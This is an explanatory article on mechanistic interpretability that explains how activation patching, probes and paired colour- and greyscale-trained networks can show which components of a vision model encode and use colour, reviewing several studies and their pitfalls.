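# Using colour and greyscale training data to find which parts of a vision model encode a visual property

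## What it means for part of a network to encode colour

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns information about it, most often the name of the object shown. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, over many example images until most of its answers are right. Nobody decides in advance what any particular weight should do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the trained weights compute. A standard question in the field is which parts of a network process a given visual property, such as colour, texture or shape.

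Colour suits this question well because researchers can remove it from a photograph and leave nearly everything else unchanged. They can then train two networks with the same architecture and training procedure, one on colour images and the other on greyscale images. A part of the colour-trained network that has no counterpart in the greyscale-trained one is a candidate for the part that encodes colour. Researchers can test the candidate by switching it off or by copying its activity from one network into the other. They have carried out some of these steps in separate experiments. Whether the combined results show which part encodes colour depends a good deal on what "encode" means, and authors use the word for quite different claims.

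### From pixels to components

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the intensities of red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. When the three numbers are equal, the pixel is a shade of grey. A greyscale image can therefore go into the same network as a colour one if each pixel's brightness value is used for all three numbers.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and a simple function (often one that turns negative sums into zero) converts the total into an activation. For example, a single-pixel filter with weights of 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue gives a total of 140 on a reddish pixel (200, 60, 50) and 0 on any grey pixel. A unit is the element that computes the activation at one position,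 and a channel is the map of activations that one filter produces across the image. A layer consists of many filters, and the next layer's filters take its channels as input in place of red, green and blue.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called a token. Each layer contains several attention heads and a small network. The attention heads compute how much each token should draw on every other token and move information between tokens accordingly. The small network then processes each token separately. The values of all the tokens after a layer are that layer's output, or hidden state.

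A component is any part of either kind of network that a researcher can measure or replace, such as a unit, a channel, an attention head or the output of a whole layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word about as broadly.

### Decoding, encoding and use

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, consider an experimenter looking for brain activity that represents the ripeness of an apple. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones green, activity that tracks colour will look like activity that tracks ripeness. Anyone looking for activity that represents colour has the same problem if another property varies with colour.

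Suppose a network sorts photographs of apples into ripe and unripe, and the red apples in these photographs are also the large ones. The network has a size unit, whose activation rises with the size of the apple. It has a working colour unit, whose activation rises with redness and feeds into the answer. It also has an idle colour unit, which responds to redness just as well but doesn't affect the answer because its outgoing weights are all zero.

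Colour is decodable from each of the three units, because the activation of any one of them is enough to tell the red photographs from the green. A component encodes a property, in the stricter sense, if its activation varies with that property when other properties stay fixed. If a large red apple is recoloured green without changing its size or brightness, both colour units change but the size unit does not. A model uses a component's information about a property if changing that information changes the output accordingly. Giving the working colour unit the activation it would have for a green apple moves the answer towards "unripe", while doing the same to the idle unit leaves the answer unchanged.

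Pohl and colleagues use information theory to distinguish decoding from encoding. If s is the property of interest, n the other properties and r the response, then H(s) is the uncertainty about s, in bits, and I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing r reduces it. The sensitivity of r to s is I(s; r) / H(s), and its conditional sensitivity, with the other properties held fixed, is I(s; r | n) / H(s | n). If half the apples are red and large and the other half green and small, the uncertainty about colour is one bit. Knowing the size unit's response removes all of it, so the unit's sensitivity to colour is 1. Its conditional sensitivity is undefined on these photographs, because size already determines colour and the denominator is zero. If we add recoloured copies until all four combinations of size and colour are equally common, the size unit's conditional sensitivity is 0 and each colour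 unit's is 1. So a claim about encoding needs images in which colour varies independently of the other properties, and it can still be wrong if the experimenter did not think to hold a relevant property fixed.

Papers on this topic use different vocabulary. Barez and colleagues call a property encoded if it can be decoded. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for activations that correlate with a property, that the model uses for its task, and that can misrepresent the property. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single definition would serve philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They instead ask whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. Distinguishing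 these claims matters more than what they are called, because each needs a different kind of test.

The usual test of decodability is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. It predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activations. Baker and colleagues count success as evidence that the property is in a format that later processing could easily use. A probe can fail even when the information is present. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no linear decoder can extract. Success is also severely limited as evidence for colour, because colour is already in the input and even a network with random weights will pass much of it along. Barez and colleagues advise comparing any probe with one trained on random representations.

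A probe may also find information that the network does not use, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as a main limitation of the method. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates this directly. The experimenters broke a model's activations into many separate features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely they aligned with a probe and by how strongly the model's output responded to them. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe, which are equivalent to idle colour units, changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

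The natural test for encoding is to measure a unit's tuning. The experimenter shows the network images that differ in hue but not in shape or brightness, and plots the unit's activation against hue. A unit is colour-selective if its response depends on hue or saturation, and not only on brightness. This test doesn't show that the network uses the unit, because the idle colour unit would also be strongly tuned to colour.

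Whether a network uses the information in a component is a causal question, so the experimenter has to intervene. Pohl and colleagues cite a classic neuroscience experiment in which Salzman and co-workers stimulated neurons tuned to one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they had seen shifted towards that direction. The simplest intervention on an artificial network is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to some other uninformative value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most components. Ablation removes all the information in a component at once, so a change in the output doesn't show which information mattered. For example, a unit that responds to both redness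 and roundness may matter only for the roundness.

### Activation patching and the restoration score

Activation patching is a more selective intervention that replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run. The experimenter starts with two versions of a test image, a clean input with the property and a corrupted input without it. *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student project at MIT, used colour photographs and their grey copies. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs, which for an apple would go as follows.

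1. Run the network on the colour photograph, saving the activation of the component under test and recording the output.
2. Run it on the grey copy and record the output.
3. Run it on the grey copy again, but overwrite that one component with the saved activation and let all later layers compute as usual.

The experimenter then repeats the third run for every other component of interest. If restoring one component moves the answer back towards the one for the colour image, that component carries something that the grey copy lacked and that the network relies on.

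The restoration score says how far back:

R = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

M is some measure of the output. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a network assigns to its possible answers before converting them into probabilities. If the logit for "ripe" exceeds that for "unripe" by 4.0 in colour, by 1.0 in grey and by 2.5 after the patch, then R = (2.5 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.5, which means the patch has closed half the gap between grey and colour.

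R usually lies between 0 and 1, but Barez and colleagues, who call it counterfactual effect recovery, point out that a patched output can overshoot the clean one or fall below the corrupted one. They also note that a small denominator inflates the score. If the lead had been 4.0 in colour and 3.9 in grey, a patch that raised it by 0.3 would have scored 3, even though the network hardly needed colour for that image. A score of 1 can also be trivial, because replacing everything that passes from one layer to the next makes the rest of the network repeat the clean run exactly.

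Within a single model, a component can have a non-zero score only if its activation differs between the colour photograph and the grey copy, since otherwise the patch would change nothing, and if the output depends on that difference. Provided the two images differ only in colour, patching therefore gives evidence about both whether the component encodes colour and whether the model uses that information. This does not hold when the activation comes from a different model, because two models' activations differ for many reasons besides colour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching always detects the difference between the two particular inputs. For example, a unit that responds equally to any vivid colour could score well when the corrupted image is grey, but would score zero when the corrupted image is the same apple recoloured an equally vivid green.

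Patching also works in the other direction, from the grey run into the colour run. This tests whether the component's colour information is necessary for the answer, while patching from colour into grey tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose the network answers "ripe" if either of two colour units is active. Restoring one unit in the grey run brings the answer back, but replacing one in the colour run with its grey value changes nothing, because the other is still active. If the network needs both units, replacing either one in the colour run removes the answer, but restoring only one in the grey run does not bring it back. An experimenter who patched only from colour into grey, one unit at a time, would then miss both.

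This reasoning predates its use on networks and comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In an example of Judea Pearl's, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug acts partly directly and partly through the aspirin. In 2020 Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. They gave the language model GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by that of "she". The ratio was about 0.14, and it rose to about 13 when they changed "nurse" to "man". This change in the ratio is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect, they left "nurse"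 in the prompt and set a single neuron to the value it would have had with "man", which is essentially activation patching. A relatively small share of the neurons and heads carried much of the effect.

Vig and colleagues express both effects as proportional changes from the "nurse" baseline. For a single example, dividing the indirect effect by the total effect cancels the baseline and leaves exactly R. The restoration score is therefore the share of colour's total effect on the output that passes through one component.

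### Corrupted images and corrupted training

The manipulations described so far change only the test image given to an already trained network. With paired models, the experimenter instead changes the training data, training one model on images with the property intact and the other on images where it is missing or uninformative. This shows what a model comes to represent when it has no colour to learn from, rather than how a trained model responds when colour is removed from its input.

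Testing a colour-trained network on grey images can give a different result from training a network on grey images. A network trained on colour photographs of apples may perform badly on grey ones because it came to rely on redness, while a network trained on grey photographs sorts the same apples quite well by size. The colour-trained network's failure shows that it relies on colour, but doesn't show whether the task requires it.

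A grey-trained network may well respond to colour in arbitrary ways, so it isn't simply a colour-trained network with the colour units missing. On a grey pixel of brightness v, the earlier single-pixel filter, now with weights w_R, w_G and w_B, has a total of (w_R + w_G + w_B) × v, so only the sum of the weights has any effect. Ordinary gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its own input. The three inputs are equal here, so the three weights change by the same amount. The difference between w_R and w_G therefore keeps its random starting value, unless the procedure also shrinks all weights over time. Because training hasn't taught the filter to ignore colour, it may well respond to the redness of a red apple.

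The closest biological precedent for removing colour from a network's training data is an experiment by Sugita (2004), who reared infant monkeys in a room lit only by monochromatic light (light of a single wavelength). According to Bower's news report on the study, *Lighting Up the Rainbow*, four macaques lived this way from the age of one month to one year, while four others grew up under sunlight and ordinary lamps. After training, the deprived monkeys could match colours, but they judged the similarity of colours quite differently from normal animals. They also lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface as the same colour when the lighting changes. Nine months in normal light did not correct this.

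Sugita explains in *乳幼児期の視覚体験がその後の色彩感覚に決定的な影響を与える*, a short account for Japanese physiologists, that the wavelength of the light changed at random every minute to stimulate all three types of colour receptor in the eye, so the rearing was not greyscale. At any moment the surfaces in the room could differ only in brightness, and the hue of the scene depended on the lamp and gave no information about the objects. In network terms, colour was present in the training distribution but uninformative. The monkeys could still tell wavelengths apart but did not acquire a skill that depends on colour being a stable property of objects, so a test of wavelength discrimination alone would have missed the damage.

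Later work extended the comparison to networks. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares the performance of networks trained with a cataract-like deficit with that of kittens deprived of sight in one eye, and finds similar trends. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), researchers raised chicks in strictly controlled chambers, rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, and trained convolutional networks on the views from inside. The chicks and the networks succeeded at the same object recognition tasks.

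Macaques and a neural network developed differently when deprived of faces. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes an experiment in which carers wore masks for a year so that young macaques never saw a face. Brain scans then found no face-selective regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, an image classifier. Face-selective units still appeared, though they were less specialised than usual, and the network showed no significant deficit in categorising faces or telling them apart. Evidently, a network can develop units selective for a property that was absent from its training data, so an experimenter with a grey-trained network has to measure its response to colour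 rather than assume it has none.

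## Patching between colour and greyscale images in one model

*Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, by students at MIT, examines a 12-layer vision transformer tuned for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as deer, cat and automobile. The model often misclassifies greyscale photographs. For example, it classified a greyscale photograph of a deer as a cat.

For each of 1,000 images, the students patched the hidden states at a chosen layer from the colour run into the grey run. They restored all the tokens at once because each position shows something different in every photograph, so an average over positions would mean little. They also restored three adjacent layers at a time. They scored each layer by how much patching raised the probability of the correct class, averaged over the images.

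The fourth layer and the final layers generally scored highest, but earlier layers mattered more for the deer, and the sixth mattered more than the fourth for an automobile. When the students restored one layer at a time, no layer had a distinctive effect. They conclude that attention heads in the middle and final layers are the most relevant to colour. They suggest that the final layers may score highly because they connect directly to the output, and that the fourth may do so because it is close enough to the input to retain colour but far enough from it for the network to have picked out the relevant tokens.

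### What the patch must have replaced

If the students had restored the full hidden state after a layer, as they describe, the scores would have been the same for every layer, because replacing everything that passes from one layer to the next makes the rest of the network repeat the colour run. If the probability of "deer" were 0.9 in colour and 0.2 in grey, every layer's score would be 0.7, with or without a window.

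The reported scores did vary, so the students probably replaced something narrower. Their remark that only a window of layers has a noticeable effect also supports this inference, because a full restoration at a single layer would have had the largest possible effect. The most likely candidate is the output of the attention heads. Each transformer layer adds the output of its heads, and then the output of its small network, to the tokens' existing values. Restoring only the heads' output leaves the rest of the grey run in place, so the result can differ from layer to layer. If so, the experiment measured the information that attention moves between tokens and missed colour information that stays within a token.

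The experiment also can't show which heads matter, because it changed all the heads in three layers at once. The score for layer 4 measures the combined effect of layers 3 to 5. Zhang and Nanda suspect that patching a window of layers inflates such results, because restoring neighbouring layers together may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow between them. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

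Grey photographs are also unfamiliar to a network trained in colour, and the network may fail on them partly for that reason. A patch that brings activations back into their normal range would then help even if it carried no particular colour. Zhang and Nanda have a similar worry about adding random noise to a language model's inputs, which can produce internal states that never occurred in training and perhaps illusory results, though grey photographs are much less strange than noise. Because the score is the probability of "deer", a patch can also raise it by carrying over evidence for a deer instead of information about its colour.

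### Recolouring with a predicted answer

A more specific test uses a recoloured object instead of a grey one, and a task whose answer depends on colour. Suppose a network names the colour of an apple. The experimenter runs it on an image of a red apple and on the same image with the apple recoloured green, then patches one component's activation from the green run into the red run. This is called an interchange intervention. If the component carries the colour that the network reports, the answer should change from "red" to "green", whereas a patch that merely disrupts the network could produce any answer.

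A correct prediction doesn't show everything the patch carried. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), the experimenters used a vision transformer that counts objects. They took the tokens covering one object from a run on an image with only that object, and patched them into a run on an image that also contained a second one. Patching in the middle layers changed the count from 2 to 1, although both objects were still in the image. The tokens evidently carried information about the whole scene as well as the object they covered. Tokens covering a green apple could likewise carry information that the network has already computed from the apple's colour.

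Information about a property may also lie outside the object's own tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that keeps colour fixed and changes only order. The experimenters replaced the left and right strips of an image with strips from a second image, chosen so that each replacement contained a square of the same colour. If the strips carried information about their original position, the model should name the blue square where it had named the red one. The experimenters conclude that background tokens also carry information about order. A patch restricted to the object would have missed some of that information.

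A property may also be spread over several units that encode other things too. Suppose a network stores colour as a − b and size as a + b, where a and b are the activations of two units. A large red apple gives a = 1 and b = 0, while a large green one gives a = 0 and b = 1. Copying only the first unit from the green run into the red run leaves both units at 0, which corrupts the size as well as the colour. Replacing the difference and keeping the sum gives the values for a large green apple. Distributed alignment search learns such combinations from pairs of images, adjusting them so that swapping their values produces the predicted answer as often as possible.

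*Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a Stanford student project by Bunnapradist, applied this method to ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. The network learned three invented classes. A "blicket" was a circle and a square on yellow, a "dax" a circle and a triangle on pink, and a "wug" a square and a triangle on blue. After a swap, the network gave the predicted new class in 95% of cases for background colour, 76% for the colour of a shape and 68% for the type of shape.

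Bunnapradist concludes that the network relies most on the background, which alone was enough to identify the class. The other two percentages are harder to interpret. Every circle in the training images was purple, every square green and every triangle red, so nothing in training required the network to separate shape from colour. A blicket whose square has turned red also keeps its yellow background. If the network still classifies the image as a blicket, the patch may have transferred the colour and the background may have outweighed it.

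### The colour in the image and the usual colour

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, so a test can have many possible answers. They have also learned from text what colour things usually are. Two research groups used this with a dataset called Visual-Counterfact, which contains images of everyday objects in their normal colours and in wrong ones, such as a blue banana.

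Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, patched nine models using 100 images each. They saved a model's hidden states for the yellow banana, inserted them at one layer of the run on the blue banana, and checked whether the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". Replacing the states of all tokens produced this change in 60–84% of all cases, and in 79–94% of those where the model had first answered "blue".

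We learn little about the layer from these percentages, because patching every token makes the later layers repeat the run on the yellow banana. Patching only the image tokens changed 51–84% of the answers, while patching only the text tokens changed at most 2%. So at the chosen layer, the colour information that the models later used was still almost entirely in the image tokens.

The authors also stress that no answer in 900 trials changed from "yellow" to "blue". This is expected, because every patch came from an image of a normally coloured object and so had no blue to transfer. A change to "yellow" is ambiguous. The patch may have supplied yellow, or it may have removed blue and left the model to answer from what it learned about bananas in training. Recolouring the banana from blue to green would avoid this ambiguity, since general knowledge about bananas favours neither answer.

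The same study also distinguishes between encoding a colour and using it to answer. Some models answered "yellow" when shown a blue banana. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states, and the probes recovered the colour in the image as well in these cases as when the model answered correctly. Across seven models, the rate of correct answers did not correlate significantly with the strength of the colour signal in the middle layers (0.20), but it did with the margin between the two colour names at the final layer (0.85).

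In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that settle this conflict. They showed five models (3 to 10 billion parameters) a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour it was in the image or what colour strawberries usually are. The models did well on the first question. On the second, their accuracy fell from 92–96% with normally coloured images to 18–56% with recoloured ones, because they often named the colour in the image. The researchers then kept only the images for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model.

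They patched between the two questions in both directions at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Patching from the "here" run into the "usually" run should change "red" to "blue", and the reverse patch should change "blue" to "red". They calculated each patch's restoration score from the difference between the logits of the two colour names, and counted how often the top answer changed. When they patched the whole state of the last token, the answer changed to "blue" for half of the images 3 to 19 layers earlier than it changed to "red" for half of them.

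Patching individual heads gave an even more lopsided result. Only 2.5–4.8% of the heads had strong effects. Replacing a single head's activation in the "usually" run with its activation from the "here" run changed the answer in a reported 27–74% of cases, while the reverse patch did so in at most 2.6%. For a single head, these figures support only necessity for answers from general knowledge, although Lietzow and colleagues describe the heads as both necessary and sufficient. Replacing a head's "usually" activation often removes the answer "red", but inserting that activation into the "here" run almost never produces "red".

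Ablation supports the claim that the heads are necessary. Setting the main group of heads to zero changed 68–96% of answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the colour in the image. In one model, 85.5% of the images affected by ablating the group were unaffected by ablating any single head, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect.

The image was the same in both runs, so the heads responsible for these effects need not encode colour. The authors repeated the search with images that break other expectations, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found nearly all of the same heads (19 of 21 in one model and all 12 in another). They conclude that the heads are not specific to colour. The heads seem to bring in general knowledge when the question calls for it.

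The authors also kept the question fixed and patched between the normal and the recoloured image, which comes closer to testing which heads read the colour. The main search had also found 61% of the heads that this test selected. Ablating the main group changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of answers about the colour in the image, depending on the model. In two of the five models, it changed more answers about the usual colour than about the colour in the image. So this test didn't isolate a set of heads that only read colour either.

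The two groups got different results from patching the last token, most likely because the effects depend on layer depth. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched it alone, at most 1% of answers changed from the colour in the image to the usual colour, and they conclude that such patches do not work in vision-language models. Lietzow and colleagues also patched only the last token but obtained large effects, including when they varied only the image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched at layers that were, on average, 36–71% of the way through the models, while in the study by Lietzow and colleagues most of the effect built up over a span of layers that began 52–76% of the way through. Information about the image probably had not reached the last token at the layers Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched.

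### Colour and shape in same-different judgements

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest separation of colour from other information. Its images contain two simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and a vision transformer judges whether the two match in both shape and colour. The researchers took networks, mainly CLIP, that were already trained on large image collections and trained them further on 6,400 of these images. CLIP then judged 99.3% of new images correctly.

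The authors used distributed alignment search to look for one combination of token values that carries colour and another that carries shape. Suppose the main image contains an orange cross and a brown cross, so the correct answer is "different". They took the colour values from a brown object in a second image and inserted them into the tokens of the orange cross. If this transfers only the colour, the network should treat both crosses as brown and answer "same".

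They chose the second image so that its correct answer was also "different". A patch that carried over the network's answer would have left the output unchanged, and only a transfer of colour could change it to "same". They also did the reverse, patching between two images whose correct answer was "same" to produce "different".

These patches succeeded in the early layers for both colour and shape, so a patch could change one property without disturbing the other. From layer 5 onwards, the patches did no better than chance. Attention between the two objects was rising at this depth and peaked in layer 6, which suggests that the network was starting to compare them and no longer relied on the colour stored in each object's own tokens.

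Distributed alignment search trains its combinations to produce the predicted answer, so a high success rate on the training pairs would prove little. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested the combinations on new pairs. They also took the values from the wrong object in the second image, which changed the answers no more often than chance.

The authors also inserted invented colours into both objects at once. When they made these colours by adding the values for two real ones, the network often classified the objects as matching. Random values did not produce this result. So the comparison works on more than a memorised list of colours, but not on arbitrary values.

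In a harder version of the task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. The second image had the opposite answer to the first in about half of the trials, so in those trials a patch could succeed by transferring the answer. The authors suggest that this may explain why the success rate stayed near 50% in the deeper layers.

### How much the choice of corruption matters

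Recolouring an image gives the model evidence for a different answer, whereas converting it to grey mostly removes information. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect of this difference can be in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, although they did not test grey images. They replaced a photograph with random noise, a black image or a white image and then, at every layer, restored the text tokens' states from the run on the real photograph. This tested whether the model could still answer correctly when only the text tokens carried information about the photograph.

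When the task was to name an object in a photograph, the model recovered the correct answer for 81.9% of photographs when the blank image was noise, and for 91.7% when it was black or white. On each of two tasks about position, results for the three kinds of blank image differed by no more than about one percentage point, and all fell between 94.7% and 96.7%. With simple drawn shapes, all three gave 100%. The kind of blank image therefore mattered only for naming objects in photographs, where noise lowered recovery by about ten percentage points, or about 14 of the 144 photographs.

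Replacing the blank image with a second real photograph made a far larger difference. In this test the image tokens showed one object while the restored text tokens carried information about another. The model's answer followed the text tokens for only 3.3% of photographs and for none of the drawn shapes. Salazar and colleagues infer that the model normally names an object by reading the image tokens directly and uses the text tokens only when there is no competing answer in the image. An experimenter who tested only blank images would have concluded that the text tokens are central to the task.

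The same could happen with colour when the comparison image is a grey copy: a patch may restore the answer through a route the network would not use if the image contained another colour. An experimenter can check this by repeating the patch with a recoloured image instead.

Salazar and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can affect the results more than the choice of corruption. In one task, the model had to identify the position of a drawn shape. After the patch, the correct answer always ranked first among the four permitted answers, but the restoration score was only 0.08. The model had put most of its probability on "center", which was not a permitted answer. Patching a window of three adjacent layers gave the same pattern as patching one layer, so the inflation that concerned Zhang and Nanda did not appear here.

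### What one trained model leaves open

These experiments can locate colour information that a network uses. But they all start from a network that has already been trained, so they can't show how the colours in its training images shaped the components that carry this information. In a network trained on greyscale photographs, layers 3 to 5 might do much the same work as they do in the MIT network, but with contrasts of brightness instead of hue.

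Lepori and colleagues compared several trained networks. Colour and shape were most clearly separate in CLIP and DINOv2, and less so in the rest, including one with no earlier training. Training evidently affects how a network stores colour. But the networks were trained on very different numbers of images and with different objectives, and none was trained only on greyscale images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on colour images.

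The MIT network classified the grey deer as a cat, but this error does not show that recognising deer requires colour. Patching within the colour-trained network cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on what the network would have learned from different images. An experimenter has to train a second network to find out.

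## Choosing the two training distributions and matching the models

The second network needs training images that lack colour information but otherwise match the first network's. Experimenters can produce such images in several ways, each of which leaves something different in the training set.

### Ways of corrupting colour

The simplest way is to convert the images to greyscale. The conversion replaces a pixel's three values with one weighted sum, usually the luma formula, which gives green the most weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it:

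Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

A pure red pixel (255, 0, 0) has a luma of 0.299 × 255 ≈ 76, and a dark green one (0, 130, 0) has a luma of 0.587 × 130 ≈ 76. Both become the same grey, so a red apple in front of dark green leaves could lose its outline. A pure blue pixel (0, 0, 255) has a luma of about 29, so a network trained on grey images can tell pure red from pure blue by brightness. An experimenter who tested that network with red and blue objects might mistake a unit that responds to brightness for a colour-selective one.

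The channel weights determine which colours become the same grey. In *A Kernel-Aware Regularization Model for Chromatic-Robust Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) weighted the three channels equally to make grey training images for object detectors. With equal weights, pure red and pure blue both become 85, while the dark green becomes 43. Test images intended to differ only in hue should therefore have equal brightness under the formula used for the training images.

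A single-channel image can also carry colour information if the conversion is more elaborate. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* (Haisch, Liesche-Starnecker and colleagues, 2026) reviews a method for tissue images that computes relationships between the channels before reducing them to one. Convolutional networks trained on the resulting images did about as well as those trained on colour images, while those trained on ordinary luma conversions did worse.

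Random recolouring keeps colour in the images but makes it useless for the task. The experimenter gives each object a colour drawn independently of its label, so a red object is no more likely to be an apple than a bus. The recolouring can also be only partly random. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) made coloured digits whose hue ranged from fully determined by the digit to almost random.

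Recolouring a whole image is easier than recolouring individual objects, and a common method is to rotate the hue. Lengyel and colleagues treat each pixel as a point in a space with red, green and blue axes, and rotate it around the line of greys that runs from black to white. A rotation by 120° moves each channel's value along by one place, turning (R, G, B) into (B, R, G), so pure red becomes pure green. A rotation by 240° moves the values by two places. Swapping only two channels is a reflection, which reverses the order of the hues. Rotations by angles other than multiples of 120° can push values outside the range from 0 to 255, and the program then has to move them back inside it.

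Rotating hues or shuffling channels may change which colours individual units respond to, but applying the same change to every training image does not remove colour information. If all strawberries are blue, blue predicts strawberries as well as red did. The rotation or shuffle has to vary at random from image to image, and even then the contrast between colours within an image remains. For example, a 240° rotation turns a red apple on green leaves into a blue apple on red leaves, and the difference in hue still marks the apple's outline.

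These operations also alter brightness, because they keep the sum of the three channels constant but not the luma. After a 120° rotation, the apple (now pure green) has a luma of 150 and the leaves (now dark blue) have a luma of 15. The edge between them, which disappears when the original image is converted to greyscale, is now one of the strongest in the picture.

Fixing the luminance is the reverse of greyscale conversion. In *Structure over color*, Dalton, Ellis and Rakha (2026) separated images of stained breast tissue into a luminance value and two colour values per pixel, then set the luminance to a constant. The median structural similarity index, where 1 means identical to the original, was 0.15 for these colour-only images and 0.95 for greyscale ones. Fixing the luminance doesn't remove all shape information, though. Some tissue structures were still recognisable, because a boundary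 between two hues remains visible at constant luminance.

The clean training set needs checking too. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, searched three popular face datasets for images whose three channels were identical at every pixel. About 6–8% of the supposedly colour images were grey, and 34–60% of the people had at least one grey image. Bhatta and colleagues removed the grey images from the dataset they used for training, because a network trained to give the same answer for a person's colour and grey photographs might learn to ignore colour.

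### Uninformative colour and absent colour

A network trained on randomly recoloured images may still represent colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found this in *What shapes feature representations?* using artificial images. Each image contained one shape with one texture and one colour, and the three properties varied independently. Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one property, then used linear probes to decode all three.

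Probes could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from an untrained ResNet-50. Training the networks on shape or texture lowered the accuracy for colour, but it stayed above chance. A network that has to give the same answer for red and blue triangles must stop colour from affecting its output, but it can do this in the last layers while earlier layers still encode colour. The probes may have relied partly on brightness, since the colours included white and blue.

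Training on grey images puts no pressure on a network to learn about colour or to suppress it, so the network's response to colour is largely left over from its starting weights. Comparing a colour-trained network with one trained on randomly recoloured images shows the effect of colour being useful for the task, while comparing it with a grey-trained network shows the effect of colour being in the images at all. Random recolouring is also more practical for later patching experiments, because both networks have been trained on colour images and neither is given an unfamiliar kind of input.

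### Testing both models on both kinds of image

The experimenter tests both models on colour and greyscale images, because testing on only one kind wouldn't let them separate the effect of the training images from that of the test images. The following accuracies are invented.

| | Tested on colour | Tested on greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on colour | 90% | 70% |
| Trained on greyscale | 80% | 84% |

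The colour-trained model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when the test images are converted to grey. A model trained on grey images reaches 84% on the same images, so 14 of the 20 points were lost because the colour-trained model had not learned to use the information in grey images. The other 6 points are the difference between the two models when each is tested on the kind of image it was trained on, and this is the best estimate of how much colour helps with the task.

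The interaction term measures how far the effect of the test images depends on the training images. If A(c, g) is the accuracy of the colour-trained model on grey images, and so on, then

I = [A(c, c) − A(c, g)] − [A(g, c) − A(g, g)] = (90 − 70) − (80 − 84) = 24 points

Regrouping the same four numbers gives [A(g, g) − A(c, g)] + [A(c, c) − A(g, c)] = 14 + 10, so the interaction is the total accuracy lost by testing each model on the wrong kind of image. It would also be 24 if both models scored 85% on their own kind and 73% on the other, even though colour would then give no advantage. A large interaction therefore shows that the models have adapted to different images, but not that one of them has learned something useful about colour.

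Wang and colleagues published all four results for several object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. They further trained pretrained detectors on colour or grey versions of the same photographs, with 50 runs for each. Detectors were scored from 0 to 1 on how correctly they named objects and placed the boxes. For the detector YOLO11s, the colour-trained version scored 0.851 on colour images and 0.821 on grey ones. The grey-trained version scored 0.833 on grey images and 0.722 on colour ones.

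The interaction is 0.141, but the advantage of colour is only 0.018 when each version is tested on the kind of image it was trained on. Across the study's four YOLO detectors, the interaction ranges from 0.092 to 0.282, and the advantage of colour only from 0.011 to 0.018. Most of the interaction comes from grey-trained detectors failing on colour images.

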